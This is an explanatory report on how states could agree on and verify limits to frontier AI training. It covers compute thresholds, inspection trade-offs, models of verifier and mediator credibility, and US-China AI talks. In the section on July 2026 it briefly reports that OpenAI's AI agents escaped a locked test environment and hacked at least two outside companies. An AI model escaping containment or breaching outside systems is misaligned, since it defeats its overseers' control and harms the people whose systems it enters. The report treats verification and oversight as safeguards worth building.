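# Choosing hosts and verifiers for international agreements on frontier AI training

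## What a limit on frontier AI training is, and what states must settle to get one

Companies build AI models by training them. Software passes huge amounts of text, images and computer code through a model, compares the model's output with the data, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. A frontier training run is training at or near the largest scale yet attempted, using thousands of specialised chips. Such runs produce frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced models.

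Many researchers fear that models beyond some level of capability could help people mount cyber or biological attacks, or could escape their developers' control. States could agree not to train models above a certain size, at least for a time. As of December 2026, no binding international limit of this kind exists. To get one, governments would have to agree on what to measure, how to check each other's compliance, where to negotiate, and where to put any resulting institution.

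### Why frontier training needs large data centres

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of calculations, split among chips that must continually exchange intermediate results. Developers therefore put the chips in large data centres and connect them with very fast links. The leading site in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, used hardware that cost $7 billion, and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Sites have since grown larger. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month of the size used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original run took 90 to 100 days.

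The chips are scarce as well as numerous. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

Most proposals for a limit start from computing power, or "compute", rather than data or algorithms, because governments can count chips, block their sale and find the buildings that hold them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that few companies have the resources to develop frontier models, so an agreement would need the cooperation of only a small number of players. Data centres could become harder to find under an agreement, however. Large ones are conspicuous today because nobody has a reason to hide them, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About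 AI Development*, expect that a ban would push cheaters towards covert and scattered sites. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret buildings.

### Writing the limit as a number

A compute threshold is a limit on training expressed as a total number of arithmetic operations, or as a number of chips. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of the kind that training consists of. Four quantities give the total for a run:

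training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose 100,000 chips each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest run on its published list, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

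If a treaty set the limit at 10^26 FLOP, the cluster in the example would cross it after 29 days. A limit on operations can also be converted into a limit on chips. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and about 10,700 of these chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in that time. A cap below that number would keep an ordinary developer under the limit, but it would not stop a state that was willing to accept a slow and wasteful run or that linked several sites. A site with 5,000 chips would need about nineteen months to reach 10^26 FLOP by itself. Twenty such sites working together would need the same 29 days as the big cluster, or somewhat longer if slow connections between them lowered utilisation. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

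The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both use training compute as a regulatory measure. But any fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. On the trend it observed, about 30 models would have passed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Governments worry about what AI models can do, which training compute measures only indirectly. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language guide to its report by Scher and Thiergart, describes compute as a useful but imperfect proxy, since the most capable models tend to come from the largest training runs. Better methods get more out of the same hardware. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks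 with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, or use more computing power when it is running, and Scher and Thiergart accept that a future agreement may have to cover both. The parties would therefore have to give somebody the authority to revise the threshold.

### Verification, and the fear of stopping alone

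The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Their definition fits arms control better because a government can never be certain about a rival and has to decide whether the evidence it has is enough.

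Without that evidence, each side fears that it alone will stop. In a 2025 interview, a journalist asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. Vance did not know, and wondered aloud whether China would pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) uses the exchange to illustrate what it calls the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may both prefer an agreement to a race and still fail to make one because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word.

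Suppose a government values a mutual halt at 3, racing on while its rival halts at 2, a mutual race at 1, and halting alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will halt with probability *p*, then halting has an expected value of 3*p* and racing has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Halting is better only when *p* is above one half. In this case the two sides lack only good information about each other, and verification can raise *p* by providing it.

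*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses a harsher framing, in which the best outcome is to race while the rival halts. If that outcome scores 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p* and halting is worth 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Even a government that trusts its rival to halt then does better by racing. It will halt only if it expects its rival to catch cheating early and respond strongly enough to wipe out the gain. Nobody knows which set of scores better fits Washington or Beijing, and the answer could change as models improve. Either way, the agreement needs someone who can detect a violation in time.

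An outside verifier can check much less than one might like. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything to another party, but thinks outsiders could confirm the amount, location and broad use of computing hardware now or in the near future. A good part of a compute threshold's appeal is therefore that it can be checked, whether or not it measures danger well.

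Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse compare compute with uranium and show why compute is harder to monitor. An inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much more highly enriched uranium than a power station does. A computation leaves no physical trace on a chip, so an inspector visiting a data centre cannot see what ran there last month. Nuclear inspectors can also time their visits by estimating how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon, but there is no comparable science for predicting when a training run will produce a dangerous ability.

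Verifiers would have to rely on other evidence. MIRI's guide describes three kinds: logs of what the chips did, repeat runs of a sample of that work on hardware both sides trust, and outside measurements of power use and data traffic. Access deep enough to confirm compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Engineers hope that tamper-resistant monitoring devices will ease this transparency-security trade-off. When Scher and Thiergart surveyed the technical methods, most still needed years of research, but the two note that physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost at once. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors, and governments would care a great deal about who sent them.

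### Who holds the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

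There are other estimates of how computing power is divided. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs unofficial diplomacy on AI safety, gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5% in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Korea Times. The US and Chinese figures match a May 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, which covered the performance of large chip clusters and not all AI chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the United States with half of global computing power in 2025 and forecast 80% by 2028, with 15% for China. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* reported his remarks without any method behind the figures. The customs-based estimate is the most recent and most transparent of these. All of them put the United States first and China second.

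A chip's location is a poor guide to who uses it. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of China's compute, and about a third of its compute suited to frontier training, in data centres abroad. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese firms more than a small cluster. Smuggling also makes China's chips harder to count. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's total, though its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Declaring chips would be an awkward first step under any treaty, because an honest Chinese declaration would list hardware that US law forbade anyone to sell to China.

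Companies own most of the AI chips in the United States. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the US government signed an agreement to limit training, it would commit to policing some of the country's largest companies.

The two countries also account for nearly all the training compute behind notable frontier models, according to Epoch AI data that Poleg charted to August 2026. A limit that excluded either of them would miss much of the activity it was meant to restrain. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that the US government could govern the frontier through domestic law, without a treaty, at least in the short term, if export controls and tight security preserved a large American lead. Other states matter for narrower reasons. Taiwan makes the chips, and countries such as Malaysia house data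 centres or lie on the routes by which chips reach China.

### What AI company employees asked for in July 2026

The idea of a coordinated slowdown gained unusual backing in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

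Later that month employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement addressed to the US government. It had over 1,300 signatures by August. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signers wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

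The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the developers did not ask for a pause, only for the means to slow down if necessary. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also criticized the vagueness, at greater length, because "pacing" could describe many different policies. It proposed setting thresholds for particular kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crossed one to move staff and chips to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

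Automated research may consist largely of finished models running many small experiments, none of which needs to come near 10^26 FLOP. A treaty that only caps compute for the largest training runs could therefore miss the activity its signers were worried about.

### Forum, venue, host country and verifier

The signers left open where governments should negotiate and who should check compliance. Settling this takes four decisions, though commentators often treat it as a single question, such as "Should this go to Geneva?"

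| Decision | What states settle | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | The format or organisation in which they negotiate | A dialogue between the United States and China |
| Venue | The city or country where a session physically takes place | Geneva |
| Host country | The state on whose territory a treaty body, inspectorate or monitored facility sits | Singapore |
| Verifier | Whoever gathers and assesses evidence that the parties are keeping their commitments | Inspectors whom each party sends to the other |

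The right-hand column is an invented but workable example, and any row can change while the others stay the same. If China refused to admit American inspectors, the two governments could hand the inspections to an international agency without leaving their dialogue, moving the talks from Geneva or giving up the office in Singapore. They could also move the negotiation to the United Nations and keep the same inspectors. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. That proposal concerns the forum and leaves the choice of host and verifier open.

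The choice of forum decides which states have a say in the text. A host country controls the visas and, to some degree, the communications of everyone who works there. The verifier gets to see inside the data centres. Venue matters least, since delegations that dislike one city can hold the next session in another.

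## How a state weighs a verifier before it signs

A government deciding whether to sign must weigh what a verifier would learn about its rival against the secrets the verifier would learn at home, such as how the country's companies build their models or what work they do for the military. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly for weapons, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

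### Why states refuse inspectors

Two states that agree to skip an arms race both save money, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can remove this fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. A full explanation must also cover why states don't allow such inspections.

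In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. In each round, the first state decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest in weapons. If the watching state notices the investment, it can respond with sanctions, an attack or new weapons of its own. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm, and the main results hold.

The potential cheater complies only if cheating doesn't pay. If states care about the next round almost as much as the present one, the condition is roughly:

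[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × prize − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an investment that has not yet produced them. The reward is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses. The prize is how much better off it would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the investment. With invented values of 10 for the reward, 60 for the prize, 1 for k and 0.1 for λ, the right-hand side is 5 and τ must be at least 0.44. If λ rises to 0.15, τ must be at least about 0.76, so a state has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can arm faster.

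Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Sometimes a state can watch its rival closely enough without the rival's help, using spies and national technical means (its own remote collection systems, such as satellites and signals intelligence). Otherwise inspectors have to come in, and their access must also meet a security requirement. It must not give the watching state such an advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. The tension between these requirements is called the transparency-security trade-off. When it is severe, no level of access satisfies both requirements, so there is no deal.

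Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off between transparency and security, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the inspecting state would learn of cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. The obstacle to a deal is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it sees.

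The severity of the trade-off depends on how intrusive inspectors must be and what else they would see. Inspections of AI training must be intrusive, because the same chips serve ordinary customers and a past computation leaves no trace on them. What else inspectors would see varies by site. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer risks where civilian firms own the facilities and play no part in national security, which is true of some data centres but not those that also run military or intelligence work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. Their best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

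### The evidence from arms control

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had concealed the programmes. That office also ran Saddam's personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

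Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, and the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces needed inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

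The most useful case for AI is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. The missiles were mobile and could evade satellites. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. Two changes eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy before the two sides signed. American officials devised a narrower scheme, with access to one production facility and a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their military's objections came more from bureaucratic embarrassment than from real danger.

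These cases show that officials worried about exposure and acted on it. They are weaker evidence of how often that worry is decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. The arms races they studied made up about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

They also suggest a solution in which a third party reports only whether a state is complying. This can work only if both sides trust the third party. A state may fear that the third party would keep quiet about a rival's cheating, or that the rival's spies would infiltrate it.

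### A formula for the decision

These considerations fit into a simple sum. The formula below is an illustration made up for this explanation, as are all the numbers in it. A state signs if:

R − q(1 − d)H − fK − S > 0

- R is the gain from mutual restraint.
- q is the chance that the rival cheats.
- d is the chance that the verifier detects cheating in time to respond.
- H is the harm from cheating that nobody detects in time.
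- f is the chance that the verifier makes a false or politicised accusation against the state.
- K is the cost of such an accusation.
- S is the cost of what the verifier learns about the state beyond its compliance.

Let R be 10, q be 0.3, H be 40 and K be 10. With no verifier, d, f and S are zero and the total is 10 − 0.3 × 40, or −2, so the state would refuse an unverified treaty. With inspectors from the rival, the total is 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 − 0.05 × 10 − 12, or −3.7. The table compares four verifiers, and its last column repeats the sum for a state with more secrets and twice the S.

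| Verifier | d | f | S | Total | Total if S doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's inspectors | 0.9 | 0.05 | 12 | −3.7 | −15.7 |
| International secretariat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| Neutral state | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Privacy-preserving device | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The rival's inspectors are the best at catching cheats, but the state still rejects them because the harm from what they would learn would exceed the whole gain from restraint. The secretariat and the neutral state both pass, but so narrowly that a small change in any number would reverse the result. For the state with more secrets, only the device passes. Both states must sign the treaty, so the more secretive one determines which verifiers are possible.

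It isn't obvious whether the United States or China would have more to lose from inspections, and each government could sincerely believe that it would. According to Coe and Vaynman, the more closed Soviet Union resisted inspections during the Cold War, while the more open United States favoured them. In AI, China has the more secretive government, and some of its chips arrived in breach of US law. But American companies hold more of the advanced methods that a rival would want to copy.

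The device scores well because it is supposed to report compliance and reveal almost nothing else. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks existing confidential computing, in which chips process data without exposing it to outsiders, is good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China breaking it. If the device had a hidden back door that let the rival read as much as its own inspectors could, S would rise from 1 to 12 and the total would drop from 6.1 to −4.9.

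A state may reject a device without being sure that it has a back door. On these numbers, the first state would reject the device if it put the chance of a back door above about 55%, and the state with twice as much to lose would reject it above about 23%. A device is therefore acceptable only if both sides can examine it thoroughly.

The formula ranks the rival's inspectors last, yet Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms control agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors. One reason may be that negotiators can reduce S by restricting access, as they did for the INF Treaty. If those restrictions left detection unchanged, both states would accept the rival's inspectors once S fell below 8.3. The first state would need to cut its exposure by a little under a third, and the more secretive one by about two-thirds.

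### What the formula leaves out

The formula's biggest simplification is to treat the chance of cheating (q) and the chance of detecting it (d) as separate. Good detection discourages cheating, so q falls as d rises. Suppose q equals 1 − d. The secretariat's total stays at 0.4, because its d of 0.7 gives the original q of 0.3. The device's total rises to 6.9, and that of the rival's inspectors rises to −2.9. The neutral state's total falls from 1.0 to −3.0, because it misses half of all cheating and its q rises to 0.5. Choosing a verifier mainly because it is discreet is therefore riskier than the table suggests.

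The formula also leaves out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep accumulating chips during the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years later. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time. Cooperation remains worthwhile while this window is longer than 6.89 months, which it is until month 18.9 of the pause.

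In this model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going until month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan took many of the inputs from a scenario and assumed the rest, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the results is more reliable, because it follows from the growth of computing power during the pause. A verifier that is quick enough on the day of signing may be too slow two years later. In the table, the secretariat's total turns negative if d falls from 0.7 to below about 0.67.

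Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of being watched. Coe and Vaynman count only that risk, because they regard inspectors' budgets as trivial next to the cost of an arms race. A government would face both the resource demands and the security risk.

The formula also counts S only as a loss to the inspected state, which leaves out two effects. If that state's inspectors visit the rival in turn, it gains secrets as well as losing them, which would raise the value of party-on-party inspection above −3.7. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, what inspectors learn can also tempt their government to abandon the deal, which would lower the value.

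Domestic politics is missing too. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty about domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control agreements between adversaries. A government also has to want a deal before any of this matters. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes the choice between the shared benefits of cooperation and holding out for a better outcome, and expresses doubt that today's nuclear rivals are seriously open to a deal even in principle. In the formula, such a government would have a low R, which no verifier could offset.

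### Whether to believe a verifier who wants the treaty to survive

The table assumes that a verifier reports what it finds. Research on mediators, outsiders who help rivals bargain, gives a reason to doubt this. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator who wants only peace may not be believed.

In Kydd's model, one state holds most of something that another state wants, but does not know whether its opponent would fight for a larger share. A mediator has some information about this and advises the holder. The holder concedes more if the mediator warns that the opponent will fight than if the mediator reports that it is probably bluffing, and larger concessions make war less likely. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will therefore give the warning whether or not it is true, and the holder, knowing this, will ignore it.

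Kydd's sample values show how strong the temptation to lie is. Suppose the holder starts with 60% of the prize and the mediator's information suggests that the other side is bluffing. If the mediator reports this honestly, the holder proposes keeping 50%, and the mediator expects a 20% chance of war. If the mediator gives a false warning, the holder proposes keeping about 42%, and the chance of war falls to about 3%. To be honest in both situations, the mediator must value the holder's share between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the holder does. A mediator who values it less would lie to keep the peace, and one who values it more would lie to prevent a concession that the holder ought to make.

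Kydd uses this to explain two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent Argentina's rulers a warning that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Kydd argues that they did not believe it because Haig sympathised with Britain. In 1999 Russia, which Serbia regarded as a friend, warned Serbia's leader that NATO might invade over Kosovo, and he gave way. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer sided with Serbia and the threat of invasion did not matter.

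Kydd's peacemaker lies by exaggerating the danger from the other side, and a verifier whose only aim is to keep a treaty alive would lie by playing it down. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating, and the verifier catches 70% of cheating without ever raising a false alarm. If the verifier is honest, a clean report lowers the government's suspicion to 11%. If the verifier withholds half of its findings, a clean report lowers suspicion only to 22%. If it withholds all of them, suspicion stays at 30% and the report is worthless. In the acceptance formula, withholding half of the findings cuts the secretariat's d to 0.35 and its total from 0.4 to −3.8. An accusation from such a verifier would be very persuasive, however, because the verifier would have every reason not to make one.

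The parallel with Kydd's mediator is limited because a mediator can offer only words, while an inspector can give governments photographs, chip counts and logs to compare with their own intelligence. The temptation to hide a violation also depends on what would happen if the verifier reported it. If a small breach led to a correction rather than the end of the treaty, a verifier who cared about the treaty would have good reason to report it early.

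Kydd's other model, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, is a closer match because it concerns whether two parties can trust each other to cooperate. In this model, mediators who care only about cooperation fail, as do those biased towards one side. The mediators who succeed care about the issue, hold moderate views on it and would not lose too much from conflict. A desire to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. So the warning about peacemakers applies to verifiers too, but the advice to choose a biased one does not, at least where a single verifier has to satisfy both sides. Party-on-party inspection avoids the problem because each government hears from people on its own side.

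Even a government's own officials may keep quiet about violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the process. If so, sending national inspectors does not guarantee that anyone will act on what they find.

### Studies of biased mediators

Kydd cites two statistical studies as evidence that bias can help. Regan (2002) found that civil wars with neutral outside interventions tended to last longer than those with biased ones. Gelpi (1999) studied mediation in international crises between 1918 and 1988 and found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally, which suggests that allies can persuade their friends to give way. But many of those mediators were great powers, and Kydd concedes that they may have used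 threats and rewards instead of information. Outsiders also don't choose their conflicts at random, and if neutral parties tend to enter the wars that are hardest to end, they will look less effective than they are.

Other work reaches more moderate conclusions. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, draw on laboratory research to argue that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially one who behaves even-handedly. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, concludes that parties accept a mediator whose bias is not too great, and that such a mediator can promote peace as well as an unbiased one. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that mediators from democracies are more credible because they have more to lose from deceiving anyone, since a free press is more likely to expose them.

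Practitioners have mostly favoured neutrality. The United Nations' 2012 guidance for mediators lists impartiality among its eight fundamentals, though *What's so Bad about Bias?* describes it as one of the most debated subjects in research on mediation. None of these studies examined inspectors. The results that favour bias mostly concern persuading one side to make a concession, whereas a verifier has to convince both sides of the same facts. They are therefore a poor reason to pick a partisan verifier for an AI treaty, but they do suggest that a country with mild ties to one side, such as a US ally with a record of fairness, need not be ruled out.

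### What the public has been asked

No published survey experiment appears to have tested whom people would want to verify an AI agreement. *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, comes closest. It reports a 2024 survey of 45,135 people in the United States, China, Britain, Germany, Japan and India, who chose between pairs of invented international agreements whose features varied at random. Across the six countries, respondents preferred proposals written under UN leadership to those led by the United States, China or others, and they strongly supported some form of enforcement. The experiment varied who wrote the rules and the level at which the rules would be enforced, but not who inspected.

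Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a similar experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents in five of them preferred international to national regulation, but Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States are the two countries that matter most for a limit on frontier training.

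Surveys about trust are slightly more relevant. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) found that Americans and Chinese both trust their own government most on AI and the rival government least, with the European Union, technology firms and research institutes in between. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Both results suggest that a third party would be easier to defend in public than inspectors from the rival.

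Americans also seem open to international bodies. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. Multinational and public-private partnerships were the most popular of the institutions listed, although "none of the above" was the most common single answer. People who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. In a survey by the University of Maryland's CISSM research centre, 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% in 2024. But the question did not mention foreign inspectors entering American sites, and support might well be lower if it had.

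## Where the United States and China meet to talk about AI

The United States and China, whose governments matter most for a limit on frontier training, already have a forum for discussing AI. It opened in Geneva in 2024, lapsed, and restarted in 2026 through a series of summits. The talks cover serious accidents, ways of testing models and, lately, military use. Neither government has announced any discussion of training limits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the preparatory talks, described the agenda in a November 2026 speech. The agenda included no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

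| Date | Venue | Who led | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials from the White House, the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry | No agreement |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Presidents Trump and Xi | A government dialogue, which only Beijing announced |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | A promise of more talks and a US proposal for incident alerts |
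| 24 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | A general pledge to cooperate, and spoken American claims of more |

### Why the Geneva talks stalled

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi seemed serious there about an emergency line for AI, and that the two sides authorised further talks. Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent technology officials, and China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry department that handles North America. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither government put its arms control officials in charge.

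The Americans came to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and quickly turned to export controls, the US rules that keep the most advanced chips out of China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two reasons. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. He also said they were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match human abilities in all areas, so the most extreme risks seemed remote to them.

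Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the second reason. Chinese developers follow the American industry closely, he said, and have complained openly about their shortage of computing power. In his view China did not choose to fall behind. This matters for a treaty because a government trying to catch up would give up much more by accepting a limit than one uninterested in the frontier.

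These accounts come from an American newspaper, and the only participant it names is American. A Chinese delegate might well say that export controls were the right subject to raise. The controls limit how many advanced chips China can obtain, and a compute threshold would limit how many chips any country could use for one training run. A government already subject to the first limit has good reason to raise it before discussing the second. A cap that froze the American lead would also offer China less than it offered the United States.

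Asia Society instead argues that the channel did not last because generalist diplomats ran the talks and neither side sent an institution that could test advanced models and had authority over them. This staffing helps explain why nothing survived the change of US president, but it is a weaker explanation for why the session itself went badly. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest.

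In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived discussion of AI between the United States and China. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model's ability to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments, and that the two were quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the United States wanted to start talks about a channel but had not decided what form it should take.

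Beijing then announced a government dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. Washington issued no matching statement, which Asia Society read as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment, but nothing about AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive about the visit, crediting it with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

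### New York and Washington, September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, who oversees China's economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Bessent declared the dialogue established and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

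Twelve days before the talks, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, a charge that China called groundless. Even so, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and as part of consultations on trade. The AI dialogue had grown out of the trade negotiations, and the same two men ran both.

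Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said at the summit that AI must always stay under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes this as a sign that Xi was somewhat open to setting boundaries.

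Both governments then published lists of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American fact sheet includes the same two commitments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

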